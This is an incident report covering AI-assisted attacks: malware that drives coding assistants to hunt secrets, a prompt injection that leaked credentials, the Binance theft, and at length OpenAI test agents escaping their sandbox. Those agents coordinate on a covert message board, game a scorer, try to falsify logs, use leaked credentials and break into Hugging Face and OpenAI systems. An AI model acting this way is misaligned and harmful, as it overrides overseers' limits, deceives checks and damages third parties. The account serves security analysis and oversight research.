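In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a widely used tool for building JavaScript software, on the package registry npm. When a developer installed one, the code looked for AI coding assistants on the machine, including Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini command-line tool and Amazon Q, and prompted them to search for files likely to contain secrets. The QUIETVAULT malware, which Google described that November, works in a similar way.

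The malicious code was already running on the developer's machine when it called the assistant, and an ordinary program can also search for files. The assistant made the search easier because the attackers did not have to list every place where a secret might be. The requests came from the victim's own assistant, so banning the account that sent them would have punished the victim.

GTG-50020, the criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies, gained more from hijacking a tool. One AI vendor had an automated system for evaluating software in a sandbox. The attacker planted malicious instructions in material the system processed (prompt injection), and the system disclosed the credentials it held. These included keys for models from several developers, which the attacker then used to continue the attack. The attacker got in through the model because it followed an outsider's instructions while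 holding valuable credentials. Anthropic does not say which model it was. The attacker's stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to get it failed.

The most costly case is the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29, 2026. The next day, a security specialist at the firm Immunefi saw no sign that the attackers had used AI, according to The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026). But Binance's first incident report, published on November 3, said they had used a fake job interview and an internal AI tool. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) describes the sequence of the attack.

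In June an engineer on Binance's wallet team, which runs the systems that hold and send customers' cryptocurrency, tried to install an AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's role and colleagues. In September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer. Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026) reports that the interviews included a video meeting with the supposed head of a nonexistent company and ended with a coding assignment that contained malware.

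On October 20, the attackers used the internal AI tool from the second engineer's computer to take control of two wallet engineers' machines, apparently including that of the engineer they had targeted in June. One of the two machines had permission to deploy new software. Nine days later, the attackers used that machine and stolen credentials to run the program that started the withdrawals.

Neither Binance nor the investigators have publicly named the model behind the internal tool. Binance also did not identify the coding tool from June, which was only bait. The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean state hacking unit, and North Korea rejected the claim.

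Ori Segal, who heads the security company Cybore, considers the hijacked tool the new element in the attack. UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack* reports that he argues the other steps did not require a language model: the tampered installer, the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and the overly broad permission to deploy software. He seems to be right, since the tool gave the attackers a route they still lacked after months of preparation, from one employee's computer to two more important ones. How much of that was due to AI depends on what Binance had allowed the tool to do, because any program with control over colleagues' computers would have been dangerous if an intruder controlled it, even without a model inside.

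Binance says it has rebuilt the wallet system, its internal AI tools and its access controls, and replaced the affected computers, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). Binance had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets by November 3. Segal advises companies to promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports malware, because employees who pick it up while looking for another job on a work computer have a reason to keep quiet.

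## OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face, April to July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing started with a set of leaked credentials and, without being told to, gained administrator access at Hugging Face in about a day and a half. The two most detailed technical accounts are OpenAI's technical report, published in August, and Hugging Face's timeline, published on July 27. OpenAI contributed to the timeline, so the accounts are not fully independent, but they draw on different logs and disagree in a few places. All times below are in UTC.

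### The test

University researchers designed ExploitGym with feedback from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes 898 tasks, each built on a real flaw in real software. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and must turn these into an attack that makes the software run code it should not. Of the tasks, 520 concern ordinary programs, 185 V8 (the part of Chrome and related browsers that runs the code in web pages), and 193 the core of the Linux operating system.

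In the original design, after an agent retrieves its flag, another AI agent reads the transcript to check that the attack used the intended flaw. This check greatly affects the scores. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, captured 210 flags, but 90 of them through other flaws. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's version of the test left out the check, but the agents did not know this.

The best model in May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, solved 157 tasks when given two hours for each, and GPT-5.5 solved 120. Wang and colleagues do not have a working attack for every task, and they acknowledge that some of the flaws may not be exploitable, which would make those tasks impossible. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks (22%), and Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 40% are impossible. An agent given an impossible task could work for days without any legitimate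 way to succeed.

Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's usual safety filters switched on. The filters blocked every attempt, 88% of them before the agent had used any tools. This supports OpenAI's statement that its product safeguards would have caught much of what happened in July, although the July incident involved a different model.

### The shared package service

OpenAI gave each agent its own container, an isolated environment with a command line and other tools. For ExploitGym, the containers had no direct internet connection. The agents got packages from the internet through Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own servers.

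Many agents shared the same copy of Artifactory and the same credential. They could also write to Artifactory, which OpenAI had not planned for. One flaw in Artifactory could therefore give every agent a way out, and one agent could find anything that another left there.

Some other research workloads also had access to WebCache, a service that let them read web pages under central controls. OpenAI says it set the restrictions for each workload according to that workload's needs, since some research required browsing.

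### April to early July: the precursors

The earliest case that OpenAI has confirmed was on April 20, when an agent wrote a file to Artifactory. On May 8, during training, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task: completing a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which the agent could not reach. The agent tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch the documents, but the attempt left a file there.

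Four days later, another agent was missing a file from a protein database. It reasoned that agents elsewhere might have the file, and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes, answered them and added their own, and Artifactory gradually became a message board. The shared credential already allowed this, so the agents did not need to exploit a flaw.

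On May 13, two months before the intrusion, an OpenAI agent with web access through WebCache was looking for the same missing protein file. It guessed that the file came from Hugging Face and searched the site for it, using a credential that a Hugging Face user had accidentally made public.

Agents first reached the internet through Artifactory on May 26. They exploited a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a server send requests for them. According to OpenAI's timeline, this let the agents reach any outside address, but the timeline also lists June 4 as the first date of such access.

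On the same day, agents with WebCache access found six more exposed Hugging Face credentials. They used these to create a repository and set up a small application on Hugging Face that relayed their web requests. The first request was a Google search for a file they had been trying to download. This episode happened in an unrelated research workload, and OpenAI has no evidence that it is connected to the July intrusion, but the pattern was much the same. An OpenAI team noticed some of the agents' activity at about that time.

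*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the next steps from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. On June 11 the company started training a new, "highly persistent" experimental model that had access to Artifactory and could read the messages earlier agents had left. This was probably the model that later drove the intrusion. OpenAI's technical report says the model behind the intrusion was trained while the message board and the route to the internet were both open.

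On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym found a flaw in how Artifactory renewed access tokens and used it to turn the ordinary shared credential into an administrator credential. They created administrator accounts and installed add-ons that let them run commands on the service. They kept this access until July 4, when their traffic overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working.

OpenAI took the service offline on July 5 and started a clean copy early the next morning. It removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and reported the flaw to JFrog. It resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. OpenAI had repaired the flaw it knew about, but agents still shared a service that could reach the internet.

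### July 8 to 10: out of the sandbox

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, some with budgets that let them run for several days. They regained internet access at 00:06 on July 8, less than two days after OpenAI started the clean copy of Artifactory. The first page an agent reached was on the public bug tracker for Chromium, the software behind Chrome. ExploitGym's browser tasks come from the same site, so the agent was very likely looking for information about its task.

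Later that day, agents found another way to leave messages in Artifactory and set up new message boards. They asked one another for public material about OpenAI's evaluations that might be on Hugging Face.

On July 9, two agents independently gained root access to the virtual machines that contained their sandboxes. One of them then tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It got around the controls by exploiting further flaws in Artifactory, the package service. This worked only because the controls made an exception for that service.

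The agents could reach the internet through Artifactory, but it could send only limited kinds of requests. They found a better base on Modal, a company that rents out computing power. A Modal customer had set up an application for testing code and labelled it CyberGym, after a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. The agents took over the application's container, which let them run programs outside OpenAI's network, send any web request and store their tools.

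The two companies give different times for this takeover. Hugging Face puts the first root-level command at 04:01 on July 9, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI puts the first code execution at 08:30 and the first confirmed root access at 11:34. The earlier time is probably right, because Hugging Face worked from logs it recovered from the machine. It is also unclear how well the customer had protected the application. OpenAI says the application required no authentication, but its timeline mentions an access key, and Willison describes a weak key.

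That evening, agents found another leaked credential in a public archive of pasted text. It belonged to a user of a service that stores software files, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". Within an hour, the agents were using the account to store data and attack tools.

On the morning of July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset on the site. All of them allowed uploading as well as reading. The agent posted them on the message board. For the rest of the day, other agents tried to open accounts and asked for access to private datasets. They gained access to a few, but some requests failed because they looked automated. The agents had used other people's accounts but had not yet broken into Hugging Face's own systems.

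### July 11 to 13: inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face automatically processes uploaded datasets so that others can preview them. The programs that do this, called workers, run on its production systems and routinely open files from strangers. At 04:35 on Saturday, July 11, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to exploit a flaw in this process. Three minutes later a worker opened it and returned its own private settings, including production credentials. By 05:04 these were on the message board.

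This first flaw let the agents read files but not run commands. In the afternoon they found a second flaw, a template injection, in which software treats text from an outsider as code. They used it to run their first command on a worker at 16:07. An agent then wrote a small program that let them control many workers at once, passing commands and results through a public dataset on Hugging Face. They eventually ran code on 41 workers.

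Hugging Face uses Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across groups of machines called clusters. From the workers, agents gained root access to at least one of the underlying machines and collected credentials for other systems. At 22:43, one stolen credential gave them administrator access to several clusters, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The credential belonged to a shared account that somebody had mistakenly given the highest level of rights.

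OpenAI describes the administrator access around midnight more cautiously, saying that agents could list what a cluster contained but could not change it. But early on July 12, agents started new programs in two other clusters, one of them with full access to the underlying machine, so by then they could make changes. OpenAI says the agents went from running code on a single worker to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Based on the times Hugging Face gives, they had the decisive credential in less than seven hours.

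noze considers the mistake with the shared account more important at that moment than all the zero-days in the attack. That is fair for this last step. But the agents could only exploit the mistake because flaws in the dataset process had let them in, and those flaws would have done considerable damage anyway.

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all those that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended them, but could not find out why. Activity on the message board fell sharply, but the intrusion continued without the coordinators, and some of the most serious thefts came afterwards.

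Agents had obtained a key that Hugging Face used to sign access tokens, so they could forge their own. They used a forged token to download a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's account, and that evening another agent copied it into OpenAI's environment through Artifactory. Agents also took a smaller private CyberGym archive, encrypted it and uploaded it in pieces to a public dataset. Late that night they connected the machine on Modal to Hugging Face's company VPN, which got them past the network protections around the company's source code. By 00:50 on July 13 they had downloaded four private code repositories.

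One agent then altered a private repository and proposed the change to Hugging Face's developers under a misleading description. The proposal automatically started the company's software tests, which ran the agent's code. The proposal was later closed, and the change never reached a released product. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access the same day, and the last agent action it recovered is from 14:14.

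### What the 17,600 actions count

Hugging Face's figure of about 17,600 actions is easy to misread as the number of attacks on Hugging Face. As the extract quoted by Schneier explains, the actions are the commands and test submissions that the company could recover from logs on the machine on Modal, matched against its own records. It sorted them into about 6,280 groups of related actions. noze gives the totals for each day:

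| Date | Actions recovered | Main activity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 9 | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's environment and setting up a base |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Searching for ways in |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Breaking in and spreading between clusters |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data out and removing traces |

The agents first entered Hugging Face's production systems on July 11, so at least 28% of the actions came before the break-in. Hugging Face later also corrected its description of the length. Dubach notes that the recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents were inside the company's systems for only about two and a half.

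The figure also excludes the agents' messages to one another, which number in the tens of thousands, and most of what they did inside OpenAI's own network. It is a minimum for what they did through one outside machine.

### Which model did what

Two OpenAI models took part in the intrusion. One was an unreleased internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used it. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the internal model ran about 95% of the agents in the attack and Sol about 5%. A search for agents that had used the main message board found 1,196 transcripts, of which 122 (about 10%) came from Sol.

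The internal model's agents took almost every new step that OpenAI attributes to a particular model. They found the 14 credentials, uploaded the first malicious dataset, wrote the program that controlled the workers, and gained root access and administrator rights.

Sol's agents mostly repeated what others had found. One tested leaked credentials and created a repository on Hugging Face. Another reproduced the code execution on a different worker, but Hugging Face's controls blocked its attempt to get further into the cluster. Two more used stolen production credentials to read rows from protected datasets, and one of them copied the rows it read into a public dataset. At Organization 1, a Sol agent added a label to an existing file repository.

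OpenAI says the two models are similar in scale, so the difference between them probably comes from training rather than size. Sol's small part still matters because companies and individuals can already use the model, though with classifiers and other safeguards that OpenAI had removed or reduced for the test. Under those test conditions, Sol could repeat an attack on a production system once another agent had worked it out. The record does not show whether Sol could have found the way in by itself.

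### The attack on OpenAI's own systems

While some agents were attacking Hugging Face, others attacked the company that was testing them. OpenAI says the attacks on the testing company did not contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion, though both groups of agents used the same package service and the same account at Organization 1.

On July 9, an agent used a new zero-day in Artifactory to replace a trusted piece of test software with a version it controlled. It was trying to get its assigned target to run the altered version, which would have let it complete its task. OpenAI found no evidence that any system had loaded the altered version.

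On July 13, agents used another zero-day to run code on Artifactory itself and steal the key it used to sign credentials. They could then make themselves administrators again, a week after OpenAI had installed the clean copy.

The most extensive damage came on July 19, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. Agents used a recently published flaw in Linux to gain root access to the machine that Artifactory ran on, and moved from there to other machines. In a separate run on the same day, agents found the stolen key and the forging code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to become administrators. This second group ran on a third model, another internal one from the same family as OpenAI's next model, Astra, but with different later training.

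By the end of that day, agents had full control of a research cluster in OpenAI's cloud and had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. They had also created connections that may have exposed part of the internal research systems to the public internet. At 17:34, one agent solved an ExploitGym task by developing a working attack, as the test intended. Three minutes later, OpenAI's staff began shutting the test down after an alert around midday.

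Willison (2026) pointed out on July 28 that the release notes for a new version of Artifactory credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws. The agents may not have used all eight, because OpenAI's models found some of them during the review that followed.

### The damage

| Affected party | What the agents reached | What investigators found no sign of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 41 workers, several clusters, an internal database, four private code repositories, five customer datasets and many credentials | Changes to public models, datasets or released software, or bulk copying of the database |
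| Modal's customer | Full control of one container | A breach of Modal's own platform |
| Organization 1 | One user's account, which they used for storage | Harm to its systems or other data |
| OpenAI | Administrator rights over Artifactory and a research cluster, and 956 secrets | Effects on customer data or products |

Most of these findings come from OpenAI or the affected companies. Hugging Face says the five datasets and records of searches on its dataset service are the only customer content the agents accessed, but the agents reached much more than that. They stole credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, VPN, code storage and internal messaging, along with dozens of keys for other companies' services. Hugging Face's controls refused 84 operations on its stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still read one object that contained 136 keys.

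The contents of the five datasets are also less certain than early accounts suggested. noze wrote that they held solutions to ExploitGym and CyberGym. On July 30, Hugging Face replaced its own wording about answer keys and now says only that the datasets' names and files suggest a connection with the two benchmarks.

noze also reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes to its code. OpenAI's report does describe one, the proposal of July 13. Dubach's summary is more precise: no unauthorised change was part of any software that Hugging Face released. The agents had the rights to do much worse, and a malicious package from Hugging Face could have reached a very large number of machines.

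The damage to Modal's customer is the hardest to judge. According to Dubach, Hugging Face says only that an unknown third party set up the application. The customer lost control of the container for several days, while it was used as a base for an attack on another company.

OpenAI counted four outside accounts, each on a different service, that its agents used during the Hugging Face incident. The agents used one as a relay and another for storage, and only read data from the other two. Agents also used a few more accounts during other evaluations. The credentials for all these accounts were already public, but that did not give OpenAI's agents permission to use them.

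The agents also stored stolen material in two public repositories, where anyone who found it could have downloaded it. The security firm HiddenLayer came across the repositories and retrieved 510 of the 547 objects described in its *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*. The retrieved objects included the agents' tools, the output of their commands and stolen files with most of their contents intact.

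## How the Hugging Face intrusion was detected, traced and disclosed, June to August 2026

OpenAI staff saw warning signs three times before the agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board, as well as internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on July 5, responders discovered that agents had taken over Artifactory, the shared package service. OpenAI continued testing after each of these warnings.

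### The alerts before July 11

The June 27 alert flagged a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines on a network to see which services respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. According to OpenAI's technical report, they also found that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a way into other parts of the network. Responders had identified two central elements of the July intrusion two weeks before it happened, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

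OpenAI has not explained this advice. A hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious traffic, so the staff may have thought the port sweep was normal. Agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the previous evening, but their first known command through an add-on there came on June 29, so stopping the run on June 27 might have prevented it. That alone would not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents that broke in came from a later launch of the test. To prevent the break-in, someone would also have had to ask why agents in separate tests could write to the same service.

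The responders who investigated Artifactory's outage on July 5 found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised repositories, add-ons that could run commands, and altered settings. They concluded that someone or something had gained administrator rights. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. The June 27 responders had known about the board for eight days, but the information did not reach the people deciding what to fix. Rebuilding Artifactory erased the old messages only as a side effect.

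OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), which covers the company's talk at the Black Hat security conference. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on July 6. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight.

The company's next reported alert came on July 19. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published alongside the technical report, says OpenAI was already using software to monitor the chain of thought in many frontier training runs and most internal coding work. OpenAI did not run this software on the evaluations involved in the incident, so no monitor was checking when the agents wrote openly about attacking an outside company.

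OpenAI says the connection was missed partly because behaviour like this does not fall clearly under either safety or security, so several specialist teams may need to work together to recognise it. That could explain why nobody linked the notes seen in May to the outage in July, but not the decision of June 27, when the responders knew about both the message board and the movement through the network. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. The outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues dealt with the agents' behaviour, so what is known about the staff's decisions comes from OpenAI.

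### Detection at Hugging Face

Hugging Face used a language model to separate real warnings from everyday noise in its security records. Several of these warnings together revealed the break-in. The company cut off the agents' access on Monday, July 13, more than 57 hours after they first got into its production systems. Most of that time fell on a weekend. The improvements Hugging Face listed on July 16 included alerts that reach a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

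The team closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing credentials. It also brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens and check recent activity on their accounts.

The team used AI agents to analyze the attacker's action log, reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

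### Why hosted models refused the forensic work

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, which required sending them large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. The providers' safety filters blocked these requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face did not name the providers, but The Stack's *Hugging Face hacked* describes the models as American.

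The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, and ran it on the company's own machines, so no outside provider could block the requests, and the attack data and stolen credentials stayed inside the company.

The attackers behind GTG-1002 got help from Claude by pretending to be security testers, so filters that accept every such claim will let criminals through, but rejecting them all will turn away victims. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models, but it advised defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. This is good advice for a company with plenty of computing power, but many potential victims lack the hardware to run a large model.

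On July 21, OpenAI said it had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme and was helping the company use OpenAI's models to improve its defences. It encouraged other defenders to apply. Joining before an attack could help a company, provided membership also lifts the filters on this kind of work, and would spare it from having to apply during an emergency. Members would still have to send sensitive evidence to an outside provider, which is a good reason to keep a local model ready as well.

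Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. Depending on its terms, such a ban could have kept Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2.

### How the companies made the connection

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it wrongly suspected that the agents were using either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions. It was closer to the truth in observing that the software around the model looked like a harness for security research.

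OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet know that its own models were responsible.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving the identities and access rights that Artifactory used. Staff linked the alert to ExploitGym and began stopping the test at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read the 956 stored secrets and gained root access to the machine running Artifactory. An earlier shutdown could have prevented much of the damage to OpenAI's own systems.

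In the first hours of July 20, responders shut down six programs that the models had started, removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created, and disabled 311 repositories used for messages. They also examined files that agents had stored at Organization 1, the unnamed file-storage service. These files included credentials for Hugging Face.

OpenAI asked Hugging Face to help revoke the credentials. According to Willison's account of the Black Hat talk, Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because of the attack, which is how OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI's technical report confirms the earlier revocation for only two of the credentials.

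In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same Organization 1 account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The account and the server name made it very unlikely that two unrelated intruders had obtained the same credentials. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found the server name, so it is unclear whether Hugging Face could have identified OpenAI sooner.

OpenAI discovered its role in the intrusion partly by luck. The agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems triggered the July 19 alert, and without that second attack, the discovery might have taken much longer.

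OpenAI wrote in its first public statement that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was true of the July 19 alert, but readers could easily have thought OpenAI had caught the Hugging Face attack on its own. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) cites Reuters sources who said OpenAI did not know what had happened until after the attack was contained, and the August report supports their account.

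### How OpenAI's account changed

OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, the day after discovering it, and gave the remaining details over the next five weeks.

| Date | Form | Main additions and corrections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 21 | First statement | OpenAI's models were responsible and had escaped through a zero-day in unnamed package software |
| July 28 | Update | The software was Artifactory, the "pre-release" model was an internal prototype, and agents had also used four accounts on four other services |
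| July 29 | Update | The security company CrowdStrike was checking the findings, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research were studying the agents' behaviour |
| August 5 | Black Hat talk | Agents had used a message board since May, taken over Artifactory before the July intrusion, and attacked OpenAI's own systems |
| August 26 | Technical report and blog post | Staff had seen warning signs in late May and on June 27 |

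The first statement did not give the date of the attack. Fortune (2026) pointed out on July 24 that the only public clue to the date was Hugging Face's phrase "earlier this week". When journalists questioned OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, he said the company was still investigating. OpenAI promised to publish a technical report after its review.

In the July 28 update, OpenAI said that no model planned for an upcoming release had helped exploit Hugging Face. Only in August did it disclose that a model related to the forthcoming Astra had taken part in the July 19 attack on OpenAI's own systems. The July statement was still accurate, but only because it was limited to Hugging Face.

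OpenAI also said on July 28 that it had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. It later said it had shut down all known workloads using that family of models by July 23 and stopped training and using the prototype on July 25. On July 29 it shut down one more version from the family that it had missed.

The description of the escape also changed. On July 21, OpenAI said the models had moved through its research network until they reached a machine with internet access. According to the August report, they got out through a single shared service and were already online a day before any of them gained root access to the machines around their sandboxes.

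The Black Hat talk added more than either July update. It disclosed that agents in separate test runs had communicated, passing tools and credentials to agents working on other tasks. Neither of the technical documents the companies had published by then mentioned this communication, according to noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* (2026).

SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reported that the investigation was still under way and that OpenAI was using AI to search more than seven billion log entries. It also reported that a second zero-day in Artifactory, which let agents run code on the service, had led to the Hugging Face attack. But the August report dates the use of that flaw to July 13, two days after the agents entered Hugging Face. The August report also moves the date of the first file that agents are known to have written to Artifactory from May 8 back to April 20.

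On August 26, OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its blog post it wrote that they "should have". The blog post acknowledges the mistake more plainly, but it mentions only the May observation and omits the June 27 alert. The alert is more damaging because responders investigated it and let the test continue.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the technical report also leaves out the prompt OpenAI gave the agents. Without it, readers cannot judge how clearly OpenAI had told the agents what was off limits. Forlini also found the report less technical than Hugging Face's, with no code and none of the agents' messages from the Black Hat talk. OpenAI did quote some messages and passages of reasoning in the blog post.

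The size of the investigation explains some of the delay, but not why the first statement left out the July 5 compromise, which OpenAI had investigated and reported to Artifactory's maker more than two weeks earlier. OpenAI may not yet have linked that compromise to the attack, but it was clearly relevant, since it involved the same test and service.

### JFrog and Modal respond

OpenAI reported the first Artifactory flaw to JFrog, the software's maker, on July 6, about ten days after agents began exploiting it. OpenAI already had a policy for reporting flaws it finds in other companies' software, including software it uses itself.

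JFrog said in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model*, published on July 27, 2026, that it had released a fix for all customers. Its cloud customers were already protected, while those running Artifactory on their own servers had to install an update. noze counts nine flaws fixed in the new versions, one more than the eight credited to OpenAI.

After the Black Hat talk, JFrog added that OpenAI had been running a "fully patched system" less than two days after the first security event. "Fully patched" can only refer to known flaws. Agents got around OpenAI's early July repair through a different, unknown flaw. JFrog argues that the speed of repairs is now the leading factor in security, but in this case a quick repair protected OpenAI for less than two days. JFrog's other lesson, to assume that agents will find and use anything they can reach, fits the events better.

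JFrog also estimated that the whole chain of events used three million GPU hours, where one GPU hour is an hour of work by a single AI chip. Few attackers could currently afford an operation on that scale, although one aimed at a single company from the start would probably need much less computing.

The agents had used a Modal customer's application as a base. Modal told OpenAI that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". OpenAI's findings are consistent with this, but Modal's statement does not cover how the incident affected the customer.

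### Hugging Face asks for transcripts and computing power

In the July 21 announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. On July 25, after meeting OpenAI executives, he publicly asked the company to release the agents' full transcripts so that all researchers could study them, and to provide $100 million in computing resources for building cyber defences. He called for "radical transparency" and argued that an unprecedented attack deserved an unprecedented response.

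OpenAI posted a statement the same day saying that it was still reviewing the incident with outside advisers. Two days later it had not agreed to either request, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, which also said that Delangue was not threatening a lawsuit.

OpenAI later met part of the first request by sharing transcripts with the METR and Redwood investigators. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Outsiders could therefore check important parts of OpenAI's account, but other researchers still could not examine the full records. There is good reason not to publish everything, since the transcripts contain working attack methods and stolen credentials, but OpenAI could release an edited selection. That would let many more people study how the agents came to attack another company.

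## Why OpenAI's agents did it: the two investigations published in August 2026

On August 26, 2026, OpenAI and a group of outside investigators published separate reports on why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report covers April to July and draws on the company's training records. The outside report is by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do on their own, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the outside report runs to 91 pages, compared with 37 for OpenAI's, though almost all of it covers a single week, July 7 to 13. The outside investigators traced the agents' actions and writing during that week in far more detail, but only OpenAI examined how training had shaped the models.

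### How 1,200 separate agents became a group

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents and meant each to work alone. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of July 13. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, and roughly 95% of those ran on OpenAI's internal model.

The message board began when an agent could not do its task. It was supposed to use a particular bug to get the flag out of a program, but the program discarded the faulty code's output, so the bug could not reveal anything. After several hours, the agent left a message asking others for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

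Within the first hour, one agent had suggested how ExploitGym generates its flags. Knowing this would let any agent produce the right flag without attacking anything. An agent that had captured its real flag then confirmed that the suggested method produced the same one. Wijk and colleagues say the agents had this universal cheat within four hours, and it would have worked. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the automatic scorer to check their transcripts for the intended flaw, a step that OpenAI had left out. They spent the following days trying to deceive this nonexistent check, which led to the break-in at Hugging Face about two days later.

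The agents divided the work into large projects. In one, they tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, and in another, they tried to find out how the scorer worked. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, though the alterations investigators found were only small tests.

About ten hours after the board's first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder handed over its notes, and the new agent started assigning work. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to it.

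Agents also developed rules for sharing resources. They named owners for shared files and machines, asked others to hold off, and announced risky plans so that others could veto them. In one case a shared file vanished and its owner stopped responding. A teammate looked up how long an earlier team had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a plan, heard nothing and went ahead. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents adopted cryptographic signatures to prove who had written a message. At least one agent then seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

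Wijk and colleagues cannot tell how much of the agents' coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By July 13 the agents had still not found a general way to fool the scorer, and some of their work rested on bad guesses, such as confident forecasts of when their computers would next restart. But the group did learn things that a lone agent could not have learned, including part of the command that started the scorer. The scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer, when that agent's run was already over.

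In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra interprets OpenAI's timeline to mean that agents running on a different model found the old messages on July 19 and finished the work earlier agents had begun on swapping target programs.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

To learn about the scorer, agents had to take risks for others. An agent could set up a script to report to the board after the agent submitted its answer. The agent gained nothing from this, and a faulty script might make it fail. In the swapping project, agents shut down their own target programs to see whether an easier version would load instead. If it did not, the agent could not finish its task. Another agent volunteered to try forcing its own computer to restart. Its transcript ends right after the attempt, and other agents posted warnings not to repeat it.

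The main coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and were sometimes insistent with them. One agent promised to shut down its target, then tried to put this off for two hours. Another agent told it that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. The first agent appears to have given in.

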